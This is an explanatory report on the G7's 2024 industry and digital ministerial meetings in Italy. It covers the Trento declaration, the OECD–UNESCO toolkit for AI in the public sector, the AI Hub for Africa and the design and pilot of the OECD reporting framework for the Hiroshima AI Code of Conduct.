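# The G7 technology ministers' meetings of 2024: Verona and Trento in March, Cernobbio in October

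## Which meetings were held in 2024, and what did the ministers agree?

Ministers from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met three times in 2024 to discuss industry, digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Italy held the group's presidency that year and hosted all three meetings. The first, in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March, covered both industry and digital policy. In October, Italy held separate meetings on industry, in Rome on the 10th, and on digital policy, in Cernobbio, near Como, on the 15th.

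Adolfo Urso, Italy's Minister of Enterprises and Made in Italy, chaired the Verona day in March and the Rome meeting in October. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation in the Italian prime minister's office, chaired the Trento day in March and the Cernobbio meeting in October. Italy's Department for Digital Transformation describes how the two men divided the March days in *G7: Ministerial Declaration on Industry, Technology, and Digital* (2024).

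In March, the ministers met in Verona and Trento and adopted a single text with four annexes, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024). They adopted it in Trento, so Butti's department calls it the Trento Declaration, while Urso's summary of the Rome meeting refers to a Verona declaration. The *Trento AI Declaration* is a separate, one-page text. Representatives of Italy, Japan and Canada, but not of the other four G7 governments, signed it with sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They signed it at a side event of the March meeting, according to *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting in Cernobbio* (2024), by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation.

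### The G7 and its partners

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part (Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting's Joint Statement*, 2024). The G7 is a forum with no founding treaty or permanent staff, and each presidency sets the agenda for its own year. In *The G7 and AI Governance*, a paper for the Rome think tank Istituto Affari Internazionali, Maremonti (2024) counts the lack of permanent bodies among the group's handicaps, because policies have to be carried over to a new host every January.

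A ministerial declaration is not legally binding. Parliaments don't ratify it, courts don't apply it, and a government that ignores it risks some embarrassment at the next meeting. Ministers can still use a declaration to commission work from a named author by a deadline, as the useful parts of the March text do.

The G7 ministers invited Brazil, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates to the March meeting, along with the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecoms) and the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy. Three other bodies had the title of "knowledge partner", which sounds ornamental but in practice meant doing much of the work:

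- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does analysis for the G7, wrote two of the year's reports and ran the trial of the monitoring scheme for AI developers.
- UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, worked with the OECD on a toolkit for governments.
- The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) worked with the Italian presidency on an AI project for Africa.

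Much of what the ministers wrote about AI is based on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), the G7's work on rules for the most advanced AI systems. G7 leaders launched it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. In October 2023 the group issued 11 guiding principles, which build on older OECD principles, and a Code of Conduct, which lists 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop such systems. The digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December 2023, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The G7 describes the principles as open to revision. Maremonti reads the Code as a temporary measure on the way to "possibly more binding rules", but the ministers took no step towards binding rules in 2024.

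### The March declaration by subject

The ministers wanted their national rules on AI to work together, but they recognised in the same sentence that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". This qualification applies to everything they wrote on AI governance, and it let each member keep its own approach. The United States preferred voluntary commitments, while the European Union preferred a regime graded by risk, as Maremonti describes.

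The ministers "endorse the proposal of the Presidency to develop a report" on what helps and hinders companies, especially micro, small and medium-sized ones, in adopting AI. This wording is among the firmest in the March declaration because it comes with an end-of-year deadline. The report was to collect and assess national policies and recommend some. For the firms themselves, the ministers favoured technical collaboration and "voluntary knowledge exchanges", with full protection for intellectual property and trade secrets, but they did not require anyone to share or fund anything.

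**Competition.** The ministers called on the G7's competition authorities to "remain mindful" of how the AI industry developed and to deal with problems early. They also backed another G7 Digital Competition Summit, in Rome, focused on AI. They mentioned existing enforcement tools and, "as appropriate", new rules, which left each member to decide whether to introduce any.

**Quantum technology.** The ministers welcomed cooperation on computers, sensors and networks that use quantum physics. They saw benefits in sharing information about skills and research, and encouraged international technical standards "where appropriate". They did not name a project or set a date in these paragraphs.

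**Semiconductors.** The ministers set up a Point of Contact Group to exchange information about the chip industry, including research priorities, sustainable manufacturing, the effects of other countries' non-market policies, and channels for use in a crisis. The March wording is soft (the group "plans to exchange information"), but this item went further than most. According to the chair's summary (G7, 2024), by the Rome meeting ministers had endorsed an information-sharing mechanism for crises and two priorities for joint early-stage research: chips that use less energy and manufacturing that withstands shocks better. The summary also says that Canada wanted to keep the group going in 2025. However, a chair's summary is the host's account and carries less weight than a text that every delegation has adopted.

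**Undersea cables.** The first annex is a joint statement on undersea cables, which carry the vast majority of international data traffic. In it, the members "share the willingness to explore potential areas of cooperation", for instance on technical security requirements. The ministers were also interested in new routes through the Arctic and the Pacific. In October they welcomed a separate joint statement with principles for laying, repairing and maintaining cables.

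**AI for development.** In Verona, all the ministers recognised that developing countries need stronger local digital industries and AI that reflects their own languages and cultures. The only concrete idea, an AI Hub for Sustainable Development focused on Africa, was Italy's alone. The declaration says the Italian presidency was "pleased to continue gathering ideas", including on the hub. The declaration is more modest than the "landmark consensus" hailed in *G7 consensus reached on advancing AI for sustainable development*, an announcement carried by Eco-Business.

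**AI in government.** The ministers looked forward to a toolkit for public bodies, "to be finalised during the Italian G7 Presidency". According to the second annex, the toolkit is meant to help officials judge where AI is worth using, which skills they need and which policies should accompany it. The annex also lists obstacles, including tight budgets, poor data, inadequate training and AI systems that nobody can explain.

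**Digital services and identity.** In the fourth annex, the ministers noted that members "have different approaches" to digital government services and online identity. They asked the OECD for a compendium of those services and a comparison of how members let people prove who they are online. The comparison was meant to support identity systems that might one day be mutually recognised.

The third annex, on monitoring the Code of Conduct, has the strongest verbs in the text. The ministers welcomed a plan to "identify, develop, and introduce appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring" how organisations apply the Code. But the plan covers only organisations that commit to the Code "on a voluntary basis", so a developer could avoid all monitoring by not signing up. The UK government's summary page, *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024), uses weaker wording, saying that members would "explore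 the development of mechanisms".

### What existed by the end of 2024

The ministers used the Cernobbio meeting mostly to receive finished work. In the October statement, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), they welcomed three finished documents and reviewed progress on a fourth that was unfinished. The report on firms had come out in Rome five days earlier.

| March promise | State at the end of 2024 |
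|---|---|
| Toolkit for AI in the public sector, due under Italy's presidency | Finished; launched in Cernobbio on 15 October |
| Compendium of digital government services | Finished; launched in Cernobbio on 15 October |
| Mapping of digital identity approaches | Finished; launched in Cernobbio on 15 October |
| Report on AI adoption by firms, due by the end of the year | Finished; welcomed in Rome on 10 October |
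| AI Hub for Sustainable Development, an Italian proposal | Still in design, with the backing of G7 leaders; opened in June 2025 |
| Tools to monitor application of the Code of Conduct | A tested draft in October; version 1.0 followed in February 2025 |

The OECD's *G7 Compendium of Digital Government Services* (2024) catalogues systems already in use in the G7 members and in Ukraine, whose digital services the OECD rates among the best in the world. It is based on a short questionnaire that staff sent to these governments in April and May 2024. About 37.5 million Italians could log in to public services with a single digital identity called SPID, and Ukraine's Diia app held nineteen kinds of official document with the same legal force as paper ones. The compendium is useful to ministries that want to know what other governments have built, but the governments describe their own services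 in it and none describes a failure.

The OECD's *G7 Mapping Exercise of Digital Identity Approaches* (2024) compares the rules of Canada, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, using a template that the EU and the US had drawn up in 2023. It covers definitions, technical standards and "levels of assurance", meaning how sure a service can be that users are who they claim to be. The OECD found significant similarities and called them a solid foundation for further cooperation. The trade outlet Biometric Update was less positive in its headline, *G7 digital identity lingo aligned, technical standards not so much*. Japan and the United States were revising their guidelines during the comparison, and the EU had yet to adopt the detailed rules under its new law. The ministers asked the OECD to circulate the mapping outside the G7 and report back, but they did not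 agree to recognise one another's digital identities.

The firms' report, *G7 Report on Driving Factors and Challenges of AI Adoption and Development* (Spallone and Bandiera, 2024), met its deadline. Spallone is from Urso's ministry and Bandiera from an organisation called Competence Industry Manufacturing 4.0. They concentrate on manufacturing. They write that small firms lack computing power, money and skilled staff, and illustrate each gap with national programmes: German computing centres open to industry, France's IA Booster scheme and Britain's £100 million BridgeAI. Their sensible but rather general advice to small firms is to train people, digitise operational data before buying AI, start where the return looks highest, and consider buying a system, since building one costs more and carries more risk.

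The March remit was to "collect and assess" policies, but the report is much weaker on assessment. Spallone and Bandiera give the schemes' budgets and aims but almost no evidence that any of them raised adoption. They also write that Canada had "implemented" its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was still a bill at the time and never became law. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada returned to AI adoption by small companies in *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, which draws on an OECD paper for the G7 and shows how far small companies trail even medium-sized ones. In Germany, 28.2% of companies with 50 to 249 employees use AI, against 16.9% of those with 10 to 49.

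The monitoring mechanism was the only AI governance commitment that affected private developers, and it was not ready when the ministers met in Cernobbio in October. There they discussed the findings of an OECD trial that ran from 19 July to 6 September with 20 organisations. They aimed to "advance" the scheme by the end of the year, without committing to finish it. Italy's Department for Digital Transformation said the same day that it would be final before Italy's G7 presidency ended, but it was not. The March text uses the word "monitoring", while the October statement refers only to a "reporting framework", in which organisations describe their own conduct. The ministers also planned a "brand", a label to identify the organisations taking part.

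### The AI Hub after 2024

The Hub took the longest to set up and has since grown the most. G7 leaders backed the idea at their June 2024 summit in Apulia. In July the Italian presidency and UNDP (2024) published a first report on its design, which identified data, low-carbon computing power and talent as the foundations African AI companies needed. The Hub still did not exist by the Rome meeting in October, when the presidency announced "significant progress in the co-design".

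UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) reports that the Hub opened in Rome on 20 June 2025 with 25 partnerships and 14 African partner countries. Urso's ministry backs the Hub and UNDP runs it, as part of the Mattei Plan, Italy's programme for cooperation with Africa. The European Commission and Microsoft have also signed agreements to support it. The G7 endorsed the project, but Italy started and leads it.

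A year later, the 130 African startups in the first intake had used processors on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reports seven new partnerships with Italian and other European organisations, signed in Bologna that June. One of the African companies, Crane AI Labs, had used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language. According to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi, the Hub has mobilised 1.5 million processor hours of computing time since its launch. That is roughly what 170 graphics processors deliver running continuously for a year, which is a real help to a startup but very little compared with what a large AI company uses.

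The Hub now has a part in the AI 10 Billion Initiative, a far larger planned programme that UNDP and the African Development Bank launched in Nairobi in February 2026. The initiative is meant to steer $1 billion a year into AI in Africa for a decade. According to UNDP (2026), the two organisations were preparing in October 2026 to begin in five countries and to reach twenty by the end of 2027. UNDP projects that the initiative could contribute to 25 million jobs. It is too early to say what the Hub itself has done for African economies, because the figures on its record so far measure access and agreements, and they come from the organisations that run or support it.

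### What industry and outside critics said

Tech7, which brings together the technology industry associations of the G7 countries, published a statement on the day of the Cernobbio meeting. Its central demand was a bigger role. Tech7 (2024) called co-design with the global technology industry "the only way to achieve effective and beneficial AI governance" and asked for the widest possible consultation on the next stages of the Hiroshima process. The associations supported the public-sector toolkit but complained that it could have used "more consistent input from the industry". (They had less cause for complaint about the firms' report, whose recommendations came out of questionnaires and talks that Tech7 helped to arrange.)

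The associations also made more specific requests. They asked governments to agree on what "advanced AI systems" and "risk thresholds" mean, base national rules on international standards, and fit the Hiroshima principles to each company's role in building or using AI. The request for shared definitions is a strong one, because companies' reports on "advanced" systems can't be compared if each company defines the term differently. The associations also wanted a G7 position on safeguards for digital public infrastructure, the shared identity, payment and data systems on which governments build services. They wanted to protect citizens' privacy and prevent public systems from crowding out private suppliers. The second reason is plainly commercial, but the privacy concern may still be valid.

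Criticism from civil society is scarce. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that follows the Hiroshima process closely, has joined the process's Partners' Community, which had 38 supporting organisations as of March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The closest thing to an outside critique is a think-tank paper by Maremonti, written six weeks after Cernobbio. Maremonti credits the Italian presidency with real progress, especially in looking beyond the G7's members, and considers the OECD trial a milestone, but warns that the G7's work on AI could stagnate and add little unless members turn principles into concrete measures. Maremonti recommends closer work with the OECD and UNESCO, which outlast any presidency, and observer seats in G7 working groups for companies, academics, civil society and others with a stake in AI.

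## What does the toolkit for AI in the public sector tell governments to do?

OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) gives cautious advice. Officials should start from a problem, check that AI is the right way to solve it, test the system on a small scale, and tell the public when an algorithm helps to make a decision. These instructions take up only a few pages at the end. Most of the document describes policies and systems that G7 governments already had or were planning in 2024.

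### How the OECD and UNESCO wrote it

Besides the three tasks set in March (on uses, skills and policies), the G7 ministers expected the toolkit to "act as a snapshot" and to turn principles into policies that officials could apply.

The Italian presidency sent G7 members a questionnaire in April 2024. It had 21 questions in five sections, on applying AI coherently, governing it, encouraging its use, monitoring it and building the conditions for it. Most questions were closed, so governments picked or ranked the options given, and most also asked for supporting evidence. A few open questions let them describe their own initiatives.

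The OECD and UNESCO combined the answers with their own earlier research and published the toolkit under the responsibility of the heads of both organizations. The G7 governments supplied material and commented on drafts, but none committed to following the advice. The text carries the usual notice that its opinions may differ from those of member countries.

### Strategies and the bodies in charge

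The OECD and UNESCO begin with national strategies, and count the European Union as an eighth G7 member. The EU, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States covered government's own use of AI in their broader AI strategies. Canada and France were preparing separate strategies for the public sector. Italy had a three-year plan for digitising public administration, with ten principles for AI. One principle is that public bodies should automate repetitive work and spend the savings on better services.

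All the strategies mention open government data and investment in data centres. Better public services are their most common priority, and four also prioritise welfare, health and coordination with regional and local government.

Somebody has to carry out a strategy across ministries that are used to working alone. According to the toolkit, half the members spread this job over several institutions and half have a lead body, but the accompanying table puts the United States, France, Japan and Canada in the first group, Italy, Germany and the UK in the second, and the EU in a separate category. The OECD and UNESCO don't recommend either model, because the choice depends on a country's existing institutions.

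The labels also leave out a lot. Canada counts as decentralised, but its Treasury Board Secretariat sets common rules for the whole federal government, and the head of each department is responsible for the systems the department runs. Germany counts as centralised because its interior ministry was setting up an advisory centre for AI. The centre was building a database of planned and existing systems. This is a modest but useful job, because two ministries can easily pay for the same tool without knowing it.

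### Safeguards

The section on safeguards is probably the most useful to an official in another country, because it describes rules that somebody could copy.

One of them is a public register of algorithms. Since February 2024, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required British government departments to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. For example, DSIT's *Redbox*, an entry by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a chat assistant for civil servants, lists the head of AI engineering as the person responsible, and states that no outside supplier was involved.

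Canada goes further for automated decisions. Its 2019 directive applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before launching such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the outcome. People affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of how the algorithm applied to their case. France has had a similar requirement since 2016, under which an administrative decision must mention any algorithm that influenced it.

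UNESCO designed its own impact assessment mainly for governments buying AI systems. One of its early questions is whether automation is the best solution. The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, sorts systems by risk. The OECD and UNESCO note that most government uses might count as high-risk, which would require public bodies to manage risks, document their systems and assess the effects on fundamental rights.

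No G7 member reported having national policies and processes for auditing AI. The toolkit's example of an audit rule comes from New York City, which requires independent audits of AI systems used in employment decisions. The lack of national rules is a serious gap because registers and impact assessments rely on a ministry's own account of its system, and an audit is how somebody else can check that account.

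### Obstacles and policy options

OECD and UNESCO group the obstacles under computing and other infrastructure, procurement, skills, data, and monitoring. For each they list what members have tried.

Governments need storage, processing power and places to test AI systems before using them on the public. The toolkit suggests that each country work out how much computing capacity it has, how much it needs and how it compares with other countries. Italy is building shared data centres for about 200 central administrations, as well as health authorities and large local governments. The EU co-funds facilities where companies can test AI products in realistic conditions.

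Ordinary procurement rules are slow, and the officials who run tenders often know little about AI. Canada responded with a list of more than 120 approved suppliers, who had to show a panel that they were competent in both AI ethics and the technology. The list has three bands, and the lowest has lighter requirements so that small companies can qualify. A department can also hire several firms to develop early versions of a service, which limits the damage if one fails. The European Commission offers standard contract clauses for high-risk and other AI systems.

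**Skills.** Governments compete with technology companies for the same specialists and usually pay less. The United States responded with faster hiring, more flexible pay and a competency model that listed more than 43 general competencies and 14 technical skills for AI work. British guidance advises that teams include an ethicist and someone who knows the setting, such as a social worker for a social care system, alongside the data scientists and engineers. The OECD and UNESCO also want ordinary civil servants to learn to use AI tools and spot their mistakes, and they warn that clerical workers are at high risk of losing their jobs to generative AI.

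Ministries hold data in separate systems and different formats, and its quality is uneven. The toolkit recommends a government-wide data strategy, chief data officers, common quality standards and privacy rules. France has passed a law to help administrations exchange data, and eventually aims to spare citizens from giving the state information it already holds.

G7 members monitor AI in the public sector mainly through inventories. US agencies had listed more than 700 uses of AI by September 2023, and an EU observatory covers over a thousand projects. An inventory is a good start, although it provides little evidence of whether the systems work.

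### Four cases

About half of the AI uses that members reported were meant to make internal operations more efficient. Oversight and more responsive public services accounted for about a fifth each, and only a few uses concerned policymaking.

Italy's social security administration, INPS, uses AI to sort certified email, which has the legal force of a registered letter. Staff used to read more than 4 million messages a year and direct each to one of 450 local agencies. OECD and UNESCO write that the new system speeds up replies, but they give no measurements. Their source appears to be IRCAI's *An AI-powered classification email system to help the Italian Public Administration* (2021), an award entry hosted by a research centre under UNESCO's auspices. INPS and the consultancy Accenture submitted it before the system went live, so the benefits it describes were forecasts.

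The system went into service, and INPS later said in a press release that it had sorted more than 3 million messages. In the OECD's policy database, *INPS's experimentation on generative AI* claims that AI doubled the institute's processing capacity from 3 million to 6 million communications a year. This is hard to reconcile with the 4 million that staff were already handling by hand in 2021. INPS has continued to use AI, and counted 59 AI systems in its *XXV Rapporto Annuale* (2026).

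The British case ended differently. Redbox Copilot, later just Redbox, summarised documents and answered questions about them. The government's Incubator for AI hoped to give it to every civil servant, and more than 6,000 of them used it before the incubator retired the code in December 2025. By then the trade department had spent two years adapting its own version for sensitive material, which it kept under a new name (Dennen and Chernbumroong, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, 2026).

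Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, explained why Redbox and other pilots were closed in a letter to a parliamentary committee, reported in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He wrote that the pilots had shown how AI could make work more efficient, but that "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of them. The government also closed Caddy, an assistant for Citizens Advice staff that, like Redbox, features in the toolkit, but continued developing Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations. The closures suggest that a government should think hard before building a general-purpose chat assistant, even if civil servants have a use for one, since it will be competing with companies that update theirs every few months.

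France's Albert was a more specialised assistant, for advisers in the France Services network, who help the public deal with government offices. It drew its answers from official documents and practical guides, and gave advisers the sources along with related questions and links. This design is sensible because advisers can check an answer before passing it on. OECD and UNESCO describe Albert as still in development and report no results.

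The fourth case is the US Treasury's use of AI against cheque fraud. Its Office of Payment Integrity introduced a tool that looks for suspicious payments in near real time, so that the government can recover the money sooner. The toolkit says AI has sped up detection and recovery, but the only figure it provides is the number of reports of suspected cheque fraud in 2022, which was more than 680,000, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Elsewhere, the OECD and UNESCO concede that the return on investment from AI against fraud and corruption "remains unclear".

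### The project stages, applied to certified email

The toolkit's last chapter divides an AI project into five stages, with two tasks that continue throughout. It draws on members' experience and on agile methods, in which a team builds something small, tests it and improves it. The OECD and UNESCO don't apply the stages to any of their cases, but the INPS system is documented well enough to try applying them to it.

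**Framing** means defining the problem before choosing a technology. The team should find out who the users are and measure how much time or money the problem takes up. INPS had a clear problem. It handled four million messages a year, and at IRCAI's average of three minutes each, that comes to 25,000 eight-hour working days, enough to justify a project. The team could also have asked staff which misdirected messages caused the longest delays.

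At the **ideating** stage, the team compares possible solutions, including ones without AI, and checks whether it has suitable data. INPS and Accenture compared older statistical methods with transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Both performed about equally well, and they chose BERT, a transformer from Google, because they could adapt it to other uses later. A team following the toolkit strictly would also have estimated the cost of a simpler option, such as a web form on which citizens pick the subject of their request. That might have removed much of the sorting.

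**Prototyping** is an early test of whether the system works with real data and existing software. At this stage, governments should address privacy, security and data quality, and start the first impact assessment. INPS trained the model on its own stored messages and kept everything on its own premises for data protection reasons. The early system could classify about 40% of messages. IRCAI gives no error rate. A test could check, for example, whether the model misdirects badly written messages, or messages about rare benefits, more often than others.

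In **piloting**, the team runs the system under real conditions but within limits, to find technical faults and see how people react. By November 2024 the INPS system was active in ten cities, including Rome, Milan and Naples, according to *INPS optimised management of web requests*, an entry in OECD OPSI's catalogue of public-sector innovations. With ten cities, INPS could make a proper comparison, for instance of how long citizens waited for a reply there and in similar cities without the system.

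**Scaling up** should wait until the system has met its requirements. At this point, OECD and UNESCO want governments to be able to explain the system's decisions, name the people responsible for it and help different groups of users. OECD OPSI estimates a saving of 30,000 to 40,000 working days a year across all INPS offices, where annual volume is now above 6 million messages. This looks too high, because sorting 6 million messages by hand at three minutes each would take 37,500 working days. The estimate seems to assume that the system handles practically every message in the country and that nobody has to correct it.

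A smaller Italian system has a more cautious design. *Support for the classification and sorting of certified emails (PEC)*, from the University for Foreigners of Perugia, describes an AI that proposes an office for each message and attaches a confidence level, which separates uncertain cases from the rest. If INPS, hypothetically, did the same, clear messages could go straight to the proposed office and staff would read the doubtful ones. The confidence threshold would then determine how much time INPS saved and how many mistakes it accepted.

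**Monitoring** starts at the beginning of the project, when the team chooses its measures of success, and continues after launch. INPS used feedback from staff to tune its models. It could also track the share of messages that staff have to redirect, which would probably rise after a change in benefit law, when citizens start asking about topics not covered in the model's training data. INPS could also use monitoring to check for bias, since a model trained on past sorting can learn the mistakes of the people who did it. Automated sorting therefore doesn't necessarily reduce bias, although INPS and Accenture argued in 2021 that it would because no human reads the messages.

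**Engaging**, which also continues throughout the project, means involving staff, technical experts and users, especially the people the system could harm most. The published accounts of the INPS project describe little of this beyond the staff feedback. An obvious step would be to consult groups that write to INPS on behalf of pensioners or disabled people, because they would quickly notice if certain requests kept being misdirected.

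These stages are sound, if not very original, project management, but they don't include closing a system down. Redbox needed such a stage, because somebody had to decide when to stop, what to do about the departments that still relied on it, and how to pass on the lessons.

### What the survey can and cannot show

The survey records what governments say they have. Its comparison of national strategies marks a theme as present if a strategy has at least one objective or action on it, so a single line about skills counts as much as a funded training programme. For Canada and France, the comparison includes preliminary objectives from strategies that were still unfinished.

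That makes the comparison a poor guide to what governments do. France had no dedicated strategy for AI in government in 2024, yet one of its funds had paid for at least 60 public-sector AI projects since 2018. The UK did have a strategy covering the public sector, but only 37% of the 87 government bodies that responded to a 2023 National Audit Office survey had deployed any AI. The OECD and UNESCO cite both figures.

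The survey is more reliable about which policies governments lack. They have little reason to hide a policy that would make them look good, so the finding that none had a national audit process is believable. Officials can also use the survey to find examples from other countries. An official who wants to regulate automated decisions, for instance, can learn that Canada has a tested questionnaire.

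As a snapshot, the toolkit does what the ministers asked for. It is weaker as a guide, because an official choosing between two policies needs to know which one worked, and the toolkit almost never gives results. Its numbers on systems' performance mostly measure activity. For example, Aidan, a US chatbot for student aid, had received more than 11 million messages in just over two years, but that count doesn't show how many students got a correct answer.

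Of the ministers' three tasks, the toolkit does best on the overview of policies and reasonably well on skills. On the relevance of AI to particular areas of government, it offers a classification and many examples, but few criteria for deciding when not to use AI. OECD and UNESCO do make the good point that some governments may not use AI because it is unsuitable or because the risks outweigh the benefits.

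### Changes since 2024

The toolkit's material on the United States went out of date fastest. It lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as the US national strategy, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, three months after the toolkit's launch. The order had set up the councils that coordinated AI across federal agencies and had started the recruitment drive for AI specialists. The annual inventory of AI uses and the chief data officers have a firmer basis because Congress required them by law. Governments that want a safeguard to survive an election could likewise write it into law.

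In March 2025, Canada published the strategy that the toolkit describes as forthcoming, according to a later update to BABL AI's *G7 Leaders Push for Comprehensive AI Governance in Public Sector* (2024). Global Government Forum reported that the British government was still extending its algorithm register in May 2026, even as it closed the pilots and moved staff from writing ethics guidance to building data infrastructure.

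The OECD's later *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* regroups much of the same advice into enablers such as data and skills, guardrails such as transparency rules, and engagement with citizens and civil servants. Its practical mechanisms include auditing, which addresses the gap found in the G7 survey. It also calls for rules in proportion to risk, so that an email sorter would not face the same demands as a system that decides who receives a benefit.

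A separate OECD toolkit is meant to help countries apply the organisation's AI principles. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*, Costa Rica, which is outside the G7, led that work, and officials discussed it alongside AI in government services at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum. Niger and India also took part in the session. Advice based on the experience of eight wealthy administrations may need to be adapted considerably for countries with less money, fewer specialists and less digital data.

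## How was the reporting framework for AI developers designed and tested?

In October 2023, the G7 issued a Code of Conduct that asked developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, but people outside a company could not easily see whether it had taken them. In the Code, the governments promised to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable". That promise led to the reporting framework, a public questionnaire that the OECD runs.

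### The 11 actions

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, governments call on organisations to do the following, in proportion to the risks:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, using both internal and independent external tests.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities after release and, where appropriate, deal with incidents and misuse.
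3. Publish what their systems can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, including with governments, civil society and academics.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks, including privacy policies.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
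8. Prioritise research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some of these actions would be much easier to check than others. Under Action 1, the G7 names particular dangers, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under Action 6, it wants developers to restrict access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. An auditor could check whether such a programme exists. Action 9 is harder to check because it is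 closer to an aspiration, and any large AI company could probably point to a health project as evidence.

### The mandate and the first draft

In the third annex of the March declaration, the G7 (2024) ministers gave two reasons for monitoring organisations that voluntarily commit to the Code. They wanted to "foster accountability" and to understand the Code's "impact and effectiveness". Effectiveness is hard to measure with a questionnaire, because a company can describe what it does now, but finding out whether the Code made any difference also requires knowing what the company did before.

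At their Apulia summit in June 2024, G7 leaders welcomed the development of "a reporting framework for monitoring" the Code and looked forward to a pilot before the ministers met again in October.

The OECD prepared the draft with help from experts in business, universities, civil society and research institutes across the G7 countries. In its July announcement of the pilot, the OECD (2024) credited only "leading AI developers". Involving developers makes sense because they know which questions they can answer, but they also have an interest in questions that are easy to answer well.

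The draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had 53 numbered questions, grouped under the Code's actions. Each group began with the relevant passage of the Code and ended with requests for links to supporting documents and comments on the questions. The actions overlap, so there was a lot of repetition. For instance, the OECD asked about dealing with vulnerabilities under Actions 1, 2 and 6, and about safety research under Actions 1 and 8. Respondents also had to complete and submit the form in a single online session.

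### The pilot of summer 2024

Twenty organisations took part, from five G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom) and five others (Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Israel). None came from France or Italy, although Italy's G7 presidency had called on the OECD to do the work.

The pilot closed on 6 September, but official accounts give different start dates. The G7 ministers' October statement, the OECD's call for participants and its final report on the pilot all give 19 July. The Italian presidency's summary, the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), gives 9 July, which is probably a slip. G7 members received the results on 18 September.

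The G7 kept the answers confidential so that participants could be candid about their difficulties. The public therefore has only a four-page summary, the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework*, published on 23 December 2024 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*. The respondents ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, and included universities and consultancies that work on AI compliance and auditing. The OECD doesn't break down its counts by type of organisation, so readers can't tell whether a complaint from 12 respondents came mostly from developers or mostly from people who advise them.

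Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the Code, and several thought that it could become an international mechanism for AI reporting. The OECD gives no numbers for the praise, but it does for the requests:

- Fourteen organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions.
- Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
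- Nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
- Six wanted closer alignment with other voluntary schemes, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the White House's voluntary commitments, to make the form easier to fill in.
- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers. Four of them were worried about the disclosure of confidential or commercially sensitive information.

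Most of these requests are about saving effort, which is reasonable in a voluntary scheme. The request for definitions matters more for comparing the reports, and Tech7 made a similar request in October.

### Version 1.0

The OECD had planned to launch the finished framework in the last quarter of 2024, but launched it on 7 February 2025 (OECD, *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*). Thirteen companies, none of them European, had already pledged to complete it, according to the OECD's launch announcement (2025). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank from Japan. The OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April.

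In the new form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, 39 questions come under seven themes. Each theme covers one or more of the Code's actions:

| Theme | Questions | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
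| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

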